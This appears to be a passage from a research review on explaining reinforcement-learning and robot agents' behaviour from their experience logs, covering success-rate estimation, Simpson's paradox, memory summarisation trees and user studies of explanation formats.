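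Suppose a robot has to collect a parcel and then deliver it. In 100 attempts it collects the parcel 80 times, 40 times by a short route and 40 times by a long one that leaves its battery low. The engineers trained the delivery stage with a full battery and measured a success rate of 90%, so multiplying 80% by 90% gives an estimated overall success rate of 72%. But the robot delivers only 30% of parcels when its battery is low, so it makes 36 deliveries after the short route and 12 after the long one, an overall success rate of 48%. If the engineers had measured the delivery stage from the conditions the robot is in after collecting a parcel, they would have found a success rate of 48 out of 80, or 60%, and 80% × 60% gives the correct 48%.

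The later stages often make no difference to a why-not answer. Suppose the spaceship has a 25% chance of escaping the corner by moving left and a 60% chance by moving down. If it then has a 40% chance of completing the two remaining stages, its chances of getting home are 10% and 24%. Down is still 2.4 times as likely to succeed as left. However, the gap shrinks from 35 percentage points to 14, so the explanation has to state which goal its percentages refer to.

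### Merging two states

Treating two states as one gives an action more recorded attempts, but the combined rate is meaningful only if the action works about equally well in both. Suppose a robot can reach a room by a quick route on the right or a slower one on the left, and its program ignores whether the building is crowded:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet building | 9 of 10 (90%) | 72 of 90 (80%) |
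| Crowded building | 27 of 90 (30%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Merged | 36 of 100 (36%) | 74 of 100 (74%) |

In the merged record, going left has a 36% success rate, which is wrong for both the quiet and the crowded building. Left is more reliable than right in both conditions, but the merged record makes right look twice as reliable. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. It happens here because the robot usually took the quicker right-hand route when the building was quiet and success was easy, and the slower left-hand route when it was crowded.

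If the robot goes left through a crowd and a user asks why it did not go right, the program will report that going right works twice as often. With a full log, the program could split the group by time of day or camera image and check whether the success rates change.

### A graph of short histories

In *Interpretable experiential learning based on state history and global feedback*, Kolonin (2026) built a learner that uses its grouped record to choose actions. It plays Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. A hand-written program reduces each screen image to the horizontal positions of the ball and the paddle. The state also includes the latest action and whether the player has just scored or lost a life.

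The record is a graph that links each pair of consecutive states to the states that followed it. Each link has an evidence count C and a utility U. When the ball breaks a brick, the program adds 1 to the count of every link used since the last brick or lost life, and raises their utilities equally. When the player loses a life, it again adds to the counts but lowers the utilities. Like the success counts in T_s, this updates the whole sequence at once.

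If a brick adds 1 to the utility and a lost life subtracts 1, the two numbers also give the share of occasions on which the link led to a brick:

P = ½ (1 + U/C)

A link that came before ten bricks and four lost lives has a utility of 6, a count of 14 and a success rate of 71%.

To act, the learner looks up its last two states and follows the link with the highest utility, which is the number of successes minus the number of failures. The record therefore contains the real reason for the choice. A link with 60 successes and 40 failures has a utility of 20, so the learner prefers it to a link with 10 successes and no failures. A faithful answer would explain this choice by the larger surplus of successes, not by the success rate.

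The grouping is coarse because the state does not include the ball's height. A ball just above the paddle and one near the bricks count as the same situation if everything else matches. When the learner finds no exact match, it uses the stored pair with the highest cosine similarity, as long as that similarity reaches a threshold, normally 0.9. Cosine similarity compares the direction of two vectors and ignores their length. If only the two positions are compared, a ball at 40 with the paddle at 20 perfectly matches a ball at 120 with the paddle at 60, although the second paddle has three times as far to travel.

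The learner's results varied widely with its random choices. In 30 runs of 1,000 games each, the average scores ranged from 3 to 30 points, compared with 31 for an expert human player. Kolonin then repeated the best run, the worst run and one in between for 5,000 games each. The highest average was 196 points after 41 million frames, while a deep Q-network had scored 168 after 50 million. Kolonin acknowledges that the hand-written preprocessing may give the learner an unfair advantage over agents that start from raw images.

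Kolonin argues that anyone can trace an action back to earlier transitions, but did not test this with users. Kolonin also suggests compressing the graph by deleting links with low counts. This would first remove rare accidents and the evidence for any explanation that depends on them.

### Sorting experience by the rule behind the reward

Grouping can also protect rare experiences. In *Explanation-Aware Experience Replay in Rule-Dense Environments*, Sovrano, Raymond and Prorok (2022) trained simulated vehicles on roads whose speed limits depended on road type, weather, the vehicle and other properties. A separate program labelled each transition with the rule that explained its reward, and the replay buffer kept a group of transitions for each label. The hardest set of rules produced 20 labels.

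Each group has a guaranteed minimum size:

minimum = N / (k × ξ)

Each group is guaranteed at least N/(ξk) places in the buffer, where N is the size of the buffer, k is the number of groups, and ξ is a setting of 1 or more. In a buffer of 10,000 transitions with 20 groups, every group gets 500 places if ξ is 1. If ξ is 3, the guarantee falls to about 167, and the remaining places go to whatever happens most often. When the buffer is full, the program deletes the oldest transition from the groups that are above the minimum. The buffer therefore still contains examples of a rule violation that the vehicle committed early in training and never repeated.

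The most consistent version also split each group by whether the agent was doing better or worse than its recent average. On a grid of roads, agents with this buffer scored 57% higher than those with a standard prioritised buffer under the medium rules, and 81% higher under the hard rules. Under the easy rules, the standard buffer did very slightly better than any of the grouped ones. Sovrano and colleagues compared each agent's best stretch of training, so these figures do not show how reliably the agents kept up that performance.

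The labels explain the vehicle's rewards but not its decisions. For example, a label can show that the vehicle was penalised for driving too fast near a school, but not why it drove fast. The groups also cannot show how often the vehicle broke each rule, because a transition with several labels goes only into the smallest matching group. Suppose six transitions break only rule A and four break both A and B. If B has the smaller group, the buffer will list six violations of A instead of ten. Sovrano and colleagues used the labels to choose training examples and did not show them to users.

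### Turning a robot's record into sentences

Most people would find a sentence easier to understand than a table of counts or a graph. DeChant and Bauer (2022), in *Summarizing a virtual robot's past actions in natural language*, proposed that robots learn to summarise what they have done. DeChant, Akinola and Bauer (2023), in *Learning to Summarize and Answer Questions about a Virtual Robot's Past Actions*, then trained a single model both to summarise household episodes from video frames and to answer questions about them, such as what the robot did just after putting a knife in the fridge.

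These are some of its results, rounded to whole percentages:

| Question | Familiar rooms | New rooms | New rooms, without useful images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two objects was there? | 99% | 97% | 64% |
| What did you do just before this? | 95% | 87% | 52% |
| What did you do just after this? | 96% | 82% | 35% |
| Step-by-step summary with no mistakes | 85% | 48% | 0% |

For the last column, DeChant and colleagues trained and tested a model with the same set of images for every episode. It could only learn what usually happens in such episodes, yet it named the previous action correctly about half the time. They dropped questions about whether one action came at some point before another because the model without useful images got more than 80% right. A correct answer may therefore reflect what usually happens instead of what the robot saw. Such answers are most likely to be wrong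 when the robot did something unusual.

In new rooms, 94.5% of the words in the step-by-step summaries were correct, but more than half of the summaries contained a mistake. Longer summaries are more likely to contain one. If each step independently had a 93% chance of being right, a ten-step summary would be entirely right only 48% of the time. Asking the model again does not always expose a mistake. In one episode, it mistook a book for a pen in an answer and in both its short and long summaries.

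### Searching a tree of summaries

Longer histories need more layers. Bärmann, DeChant and colleagues (2024), in *Episodic Memory Verbalization using Hierarchical Representations of Life-Long Robot Experience*, arranged a robot's record as a tree. The bottom layer holds camera images, joint positions and other readings, and the layer above lists the objects in view and their positions. The next two layers describe events and goals. A language model then groups the goals, summarises each group, and does the same with the summaries until one summary covers the whole history.

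To answer a question, a language model starts with the summary at the top and opens the branches that look relevant. It can search a branch by meaning, much as vector lookup does, or send a stored image to a model that answers questions about pictures. For example, to find out what the robot was holding on Tuesday afternoon, the language model could open the branch for Tuesday, then the one for the afternoon, and finally an image.

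Bärmann, DeChant and colleagues joined recordings of household tasks, averaging about six minutes each, into histories of up to 100 episodes. The longest histories contain about ten hours of activity spread over almost two simulated months. For each length, the researchers asked 100 questions about what the robot had done and when. They compared the tree with giving a language model the entire text log at once. Cost is measured in tokens, the words and pieces of words that the model reads:

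| Episodes | Correct with tree | Tokens per question | Correct with whole log | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48% | 8,500 | 32% | 120,000 |
| 25 | 55% | 23,700 | 35% | 422,000 |
| 50 | 37% | 10,200 | 24% | 1,055,000 |
| 100 | 34% | 10,400 | Log too long | – |

The tree kept the amount of processing almost constant, but only about a third of the answers on the longest histories were fully correct. In these tests, the system was also given perfect information about objects, speech and actions. When it worked from video alone, it answered only 9% to 15% of the questions correctly.

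The researchers also tested the tree on 3.3 hours of recordings from the humanoid robot ARMAR-7. The best version answered 13 of 30 questions correctly and another eight partly, using 12,800 tokens per question. In a run with a different language model, 19 of the 20 imperfect answers involved a search that went wrong. For instance, when asked about the last time the robot had picked up the milk, the model opened the record of an earlier occasion. Some summaries, such as "performed various actions", were also too vague to guide the search.

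In 2026, Bärmann and colleagues tested a memory that forgets, a version of this tree that grows while the robot works. Raw readings expire after 15 minutes by default and goals after a day, while higher summaries last longer. Before an expired entry is deleted, a language model checks it against rules learned from the user, such as always remembering where the keys were, and can postpone the deletion. A deleted entry leaves a marker with its time range, so the robot can report that it has forgotten something.

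The evaluation used pairs of questions. The first came after the relevant details had expired by default, and the system received feedback before the second. On histories of 25 episodes, the system answered 20% of the second questions correctly. The same kind of tree without forgetting or feedback scored 22%, and a plain list of goals that the model could search scored 72%. Most of the loss in accuracy on these questions therefore seems to come from building and searching the tree, not from forgetting.

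The list required 37,000 tokens per question, compared with 10,200 for the forgetting tree. But deciding what to forget used about 1.4 million tokens, which the tree would take some 50 questions to save. Bärmann and colleagues acknowledge that their system uses more tokens in total and suggest running the forgetting process at night. In a deployment lasting several weeks, new events took an average of 47 seconds, and at most about seven minutes, to enter the tree.

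### What the robot did and why it did it

During that deployment, a user asked ARMAR-7 whether it had reached the fridge, and it said no. When the user asked why not, it said it had never tried to. The user then asked both questions together, and the robot said it had stopped on the way but that its history did not contain the reason. The robot had answered each question separately, and its third answer contradicted its second.

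Summarising can also remove a reason that the log contained. In an example from Bärmann and colleagues, a person asks for five slices of cooked potato while the robot is picking up a potato. The summary of that event records only that the robot picked up a potato, and a later summary records only that it cooked a potato in the microwave. Both are accurate, but a model that reads only these summaries will not find the request, which is the obvious explanation for why the robot was cooking.

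The accuracy scores do not measure how well a system handles such questions. DeChant and colleagues asked about objects, actions and their order, and both studies of the tree asked mainly about what happened and when. DeChant and colleagues describe a basic account of what an agent did as a kind of prerequisite for understanding why it did it. Such an account is only a first step, because a language model given an accurate log can still add a plausible motive that had no effect on the agent's decision.

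The agents in the spaceship, Breakout and driving experiments acted on policies learned from reward, but the robots in these tests did not. People operated Bärmann and colleagues' simulated robots, and an automatic planner generated DeChant and colleagues' episodes. ARMAR-7 carries out named skills that can call one another, and its memory records which skill called which. If it grasped a cup because its skill for bringing someone an object called its grasping skill, the log contains that call, which is part of the actual cause.

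An agent trained by reinforcement learning has no such chain of skills unless its designers build one. To keep comparable evidence, the program would have to store the Q-values it compared at each step. With four possible moves and four bytes per value, the spaceship's Q-values would take up 16 bytes per step, or 16 MB for a million steps. A language model could then explain that the ship went down because down had the highest Q-value, instead of guessing at a motive from the route.

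The Q-values still would not show which feature of the situation made "down" the best choice. Johnson's Debrief identified such features by rerunning decisions, but this requires the original readings, which the forgetting tree deletes after 15 minutes unless a rule protects them.

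## What non-expert users understand from these explanations

Researchers rarely test explanations of reinforcement-learning agents on people. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) report in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* that only 16 of the 74 papers surveyed by Milani and colleagues included user studies. Some studies measure whether people like an explanation, others whether people can use it to judge or predict the agent, and the results often differ.

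### Rating a number from 0 to 10

In 2022, Cruz and colleagues tested their percentages on 228 workers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and paid each $2.50. About a fifth finished in less than five minutes, so the researchers excluded them and analysed the other 183 workers' answers.

Each participant saw a robot before and after eight actions. Two took place on the grid redrawn as an island, two in the simulated six rooms, two with the sorting arm, and two in videos of a real humanoid robot crossing a floor laid out like the six rooms. After each action, the robot answered a question about it using either a Q-value or a probability of success, chosen at random. For example, the robot explained its first move in the simulated rooms by saying that going right has either a Q-value of 0.621 or an 89.7% probability of reaching the table.

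Participants rated each answer from 0 (not at all useful) to 10 (extremely useful). They also rated their own expertise in machine learning from 0 to 10. Cruz and colleagues compared the 84 who put themselves at 0 to 2 with the 22 who put themselves at 8 to 10:

| Participants and question | Q-value | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts, all answers | 1.94 | 7.56 |
| Non-experts, "why" | 1.38 | 7.25 |
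| Non-experts, "why not" | 2.50 | 7.88 |
| Experts, all answers | 7.33 | 8.36 |
| Experts, "why" | 7.41 | 8.58 |
| Experts, "why not" | 7.26 | 8.15 |

The paper's significance tests show that the ratings of each explanation differ from 5, the middle of the scale, but they don't test whether people rated percentages higher than Q-values. The published averages and standard deviations allow a rough check. Among non-experts, the gap of 5.6 points would be almost ten standard errors even if each person had given only one rating, with half rating each kind of answer. That is too large to be due to chance. Among experts, the gap of one point is about four standard errors if all their ratings are independent, but only 1.4 if each person counts once.

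Non-experts' preference for "why not" answers is less certain. For percentages it is 0.63 points, only about two standard errors even if all the ratings are independent. The "why" and "why not" questions also concerned different moves, and a "why not" answer contains two numbers instead of one. A Q-value of −0.998 is a little easier for a non-expert to interpret when there is a higher one to compare it with.

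### A weak rival

A bare Q-value means so little to non-experts that almost any ordinary sentence might have done better. A harder test would compare the percentage with explanations that contain no number, such as "This way has usually worked" or "The table is through that door", to show whether the number itself helps.

Participants also couldn't tell whether a percentage was sound. One of the arm's answers cited the 55.1% that looks like an arithmetic mistake, and people still rated it well above the middle of the scale. The humanoid robot explained that it hadn't gone right because going right has an 89.7% chance of success and going left has a 95.8% chance, although the two routes are equally good. Even so, only one of the other seven percentage answers scored more standard errors above 5 than this one.

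The trial used percentages from both the counts and the Q-value conversion but did not compare the two methods. Its result therefore applies to percentages as a form of explanation and does not show which method gives better ones. Participants also did not have to use the answers for anything. Cruz and colleagues acknowledge this and leave tests of comprehension and trust to later work.

### Judging three frogs from a few clips

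In the Frogger study, Sequeira and Gervasio recruited 82 people on the same marketplace to judge the agents' abilities from short clips. They excluded five who got most of a quiz about the game wrong or rushed through the survey. The well-tuned agent reached level 4.6 on average. The over-sighted agent, which noticed cars from too far away, averaged level 2.0 and lost most of its lives by running out of time. The water-averse agent never got past level 1.

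Each participant saw six of the eleven types of summary, always with clips of all three agents side by side, and 36 to 50 people judged each type. Participants marked the parts of the screen where each agent spends most of its time and where it needs practice. They also rated whether each agent could reach advanced levels and whether it needed help.

Sequeira and Gervasio compared the group's answers with the game records on a scale from 0, for the same pattern, to 1, for the greatest possible difference. The first two columns below show how well people compared the three agents with one another. The last two concern only the over-sighted agent:

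| Situations in the clips | Level reached | Need for help | Where it spends time | Where it needs practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maxima (high value) | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| Minima (low value) | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| Certain | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Uncertain | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| Frequent | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.16 |
| Infrequent | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
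| Maxima and minima | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| Certain and uncertain | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Frequent and infrequent | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| One of each type | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| One path from a minimum to a maximum | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.37 | 0.32 |

People who saw only frequent situations ranked the agents' levels almost perfectly but misjudged which of them needed help. Those who saw only infrequent situations ranked the levels poorly but judged well which agents needed help. Clips of minima made all three agents look about equally bad. Clips of situations where the agents were certain what to do helped people compare the three, but misled them about where the over-sighted agent spent its time and what it had difficulty with.

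Sequeira and Gervasio conclude that showing only good or only bad moments misleads people. Viewers extrapolate from the clips to the rest of the game, and a one-sided selection leaves out either the agent's difficulties or how it copes with them. The scores in the table support this conclusion. None of the three mixed summaries scores above 0.33, while most of the one-sided ones score above 0.5 at least once.

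The rule has exceptions. Uncertain moments alone did well in all four columns, though they led people to underestimate the well-tuned agent. For that agent, mixing maxima and minima also gave a worse idea of where it needed practice (0.47) than maxima alone (0.01). Even the summary with one clip of each type confused people about the agents' levels, and viewers were least confident after watching it. They were most confident after a single clip of the path from a minimum to a maximum, which gave a fairly accurate picture. Otherwise, the type of summary had little effect on confidence, so people had no warning when a summary misled them.

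The results for the water-averse agent are hard to interpret because of how the study defined a correct answer. It measured the need for practice in each part of the screen by the number of deaths there. This agent never died in the river because it never jumped in, so any answer that it needed practice there counted as wrong. Yet Sequeira and Gervasio write that the river is where it has the most difficulty. The study found large errors about this agent's need for practice with all eleven types of summary, but some of these may have been good judgements.

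Participants also believed they were watching human players, as the researchers intended. Someone who sees a human player wait on the grass for a whole game may suspect that the player is timid or inattentive, but might judge a program differently.

### Testing what people can do with an explanation

Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that researchers should measure what people can do after receiving an explanation, as well as how they rate it. For example, researchers can ask people to predict the agent's next action, pick its goal from a list, or work out what would have to change for it to act differently.

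Tests that ask users to predict the agent's next action have weaknesses too. The action can be easy to guess, and an explanation such as "I went right because right has an 89.7% chance" reveals it. A fair test would have to ask about a different room from the one in the explanation. Predicting one action correctly also shows little about whether a user understands the agent's behavior over a task that takes thousands of actions.

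Towers and colleagues chose goals. They trained agents to play the video game *Ms. Pacman* for four different rewards: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as quickly as possible. Then they showed 100 people situations from the game, each with an explanation, and asked which goal the agent was pursuing. Everyone answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation and rated from 1 to 5 how well it had helped them understand the goal:

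| Explanation | Correct goal | Rated understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment from the agent's training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of the next 40 rewards | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Map of the parts of the image that influenced the action | 22.5% | 3.23 |

People felt that they understood the sentence almost as well as the video, but with the sentence they scored little better than the 25% expected from guessing. When they were very confident about an answer based on the sentence, they were right only 21% of the time. With the video, they were right 60% of the time, so their confidence was at least some guide to their accuracy.

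The forecast mainly helped people recognise the agent that was trying to lose a life, because only that agent expected negative rewards. For the other three goals, its score averaged about 30%.

This is the most direct evidence here that a retrieved episode can help people. However, the video also shows what the agent does after the similar moment, which may help people more than the similarity does. Towers and colleagues did not include a random clip of the same agent for comparison. The video also worked better for some goals than others. People recognised the agent that hunted pills and ghosts 69% of the time but the one that ate dots only 41%, since the two often behave alike.

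### When people like the explanation that misleads them

Showing users an agent's past behaviour can do harm when a language model first puts it into words. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 29 people, using a simulated search and rescue mission in which an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. Participants predicted an agent's next move, read an explanation and predicted again.

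The language model wrote some explanations from sampled examples of situations and the agent's actions in them. It wrote others from the series of tests that a decision tree, trained to imitate the agent, used to reach the action. The odds of a correct prediction were 14 times as high with explanations based on the decision tree as with those based on examples, and four times as high as with no explanation.

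These ratios suggest that the examples made people's predictions worse. If people got half their predictions right without an explanation, they would get about 80% right with the decision tree and about 22% with the examples. This conversion is rough because the paper does not compare the examples directly with no explanation.

The language model tended to explain the agent's actions as attempts to rescue victims as soon as possible, even when it was given examples. In a separate check of 20 situations in which an agent that explored first could be mistaken for a rescuer, none of the explanations based on examples identified its strategy, while those based on the decision tree did so in 90% of the situations.

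Yet participants had no clear preference between the two. In interviews, some admitted that the explanation from examples did not fit the agent's strategy, but liked it just as much or more. Participants could not reliably detect false statements. They did prefer explanations by a human expert to those based on the decision tree, although their predictions were not significantly better with the expert's.

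The agents in this study followed hand-written strategies rather than learning from reward. This made it possible to check the explanations against the real strategies, but a learned policy may not follow a strategy that can be stated in one sentence.

Letting people look through the record themselves may not be enough either. Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026, *CausalXRL*) asked eight experienced strategy-game players to predict how a match between two armies would continue. The players got all eight predictions right with a diagram of how the numbers of different units affect one another, but only four of eight when they could instead browse earlier moments and see which features had influenced the agent. If the two aids were equally good, a gap this large would turn up about one time in 13, and the researchers call the study exploratory. One participant also needed help to understand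 a loop in the diagram, so the diagram might be harder for people who don't play such games.

People differ in what they take from an example. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) analyses 363 explanations that participants gave while learning how a robot behaves. Some participants imitated the demonstrations. Others worked out what the robot was trying to avoid and what it would give up in return, and the study presents evidence that this reasoning helps people learn the robot's policy. A program that retrieves an old episode could encourage this reasoning by pointing out the trade-off, for instance that the left door was quicker but the robot fell twice.

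### From prediction to cooperation and repair

Someone who can predict an agent doesn't necessarily work better with it. In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026), human-agent teams ended up performing about equally well with and without explanations, but those that heard spoken explanations improved fastest. This suggests that explanations may help people get used to an agent, although the study calls for more research on this. Explanations can even distract experienced users from a way of working that already succeeds.

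Correcting an agent is a more demanding test because the user has to find the fault and then fix it. Singh and colleagues' participants only had to find the cause of a failure, and Arzate Cruz and Igarashi had no comparison group that made repairs without explanations.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a suitable comparison. People correct a real robot arm by demonstrating the right movement, either after watching it make mistakes or after being told which feature it has not learned to take into account, such as a laptop on the table. Watching the robot fail is a much stronger baseline than seeing only a Q-value. The explanation always names the right feature, so the comparison tests whether people can use a correct explanation, not whether the program can find one.

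### A confident percentage from two attempts

None of the answers in Cruz and colleagues' trial included the number of attempts a percentage was based on. Participants therefore had no reason to trust one figure less than another, which can lead people to the wrong choice. Suppose a robot has succeeded in both of its attempts through the left door and in 180 of 200 attempts through the right door. Its usual sentence would give the left door a 100% chance of success and the right door a 90% chance.

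A simple correction, which goes back to the mathematician Laplace, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each record:

- left: (2 + 1) / (2 + 2) = 75%
- right: (180 + 1) / (200 + 2) ≈ 90%

Now the right door looks better. The same problem appears in the 95% confidence intervals, which run from about 16% to 100% for the left door and from about 85% to 94% for the right.

Other studies suggest that people may not question the 100% on their own. Participants in Zhang and colleagues' study did not notice false statements, and those in Towers and colleagues' study were often sure of wrong answers. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that explanations have improved people's decisions in some settings but can also encourage uncritical agreement. None of this work measures how people react to a percentage based on two attempts, so the risk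 is plausible but its size is unknown.

Some indirect evidence suggests that showing uncertainty helps. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), people answered more questions about a team of agents correctly when the explanations included both certain and uncertain features. The paper attributes the improvement to this, but the comparison explanations also lacked information about how the agents affect one another, which could account for some of the difference. The uncertainty here was about what the team would do, whereas a robot that has made only two attempts is uncertain because it has little evidence.

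Viewers of the Frogger clips of infrequent situations were not told that these moments were rare, so they may have mistaken them for ordinary play. Sequeira and Gervasio suggest adding a short description of what each selection shows, along with figures for the agent's overall performance.

Researchers could easily test whether knowing the number of attempts helps people interpret the percentages. They could show one group only the percentages for the two doors, show another group the number of attempts as well, and ask both which door the robot should use. If the counts help, more people in the second group should choose the right door. Researchers could also test different wordings, since "It worked both times I tried it" may be easier to understand than a confidence interval.
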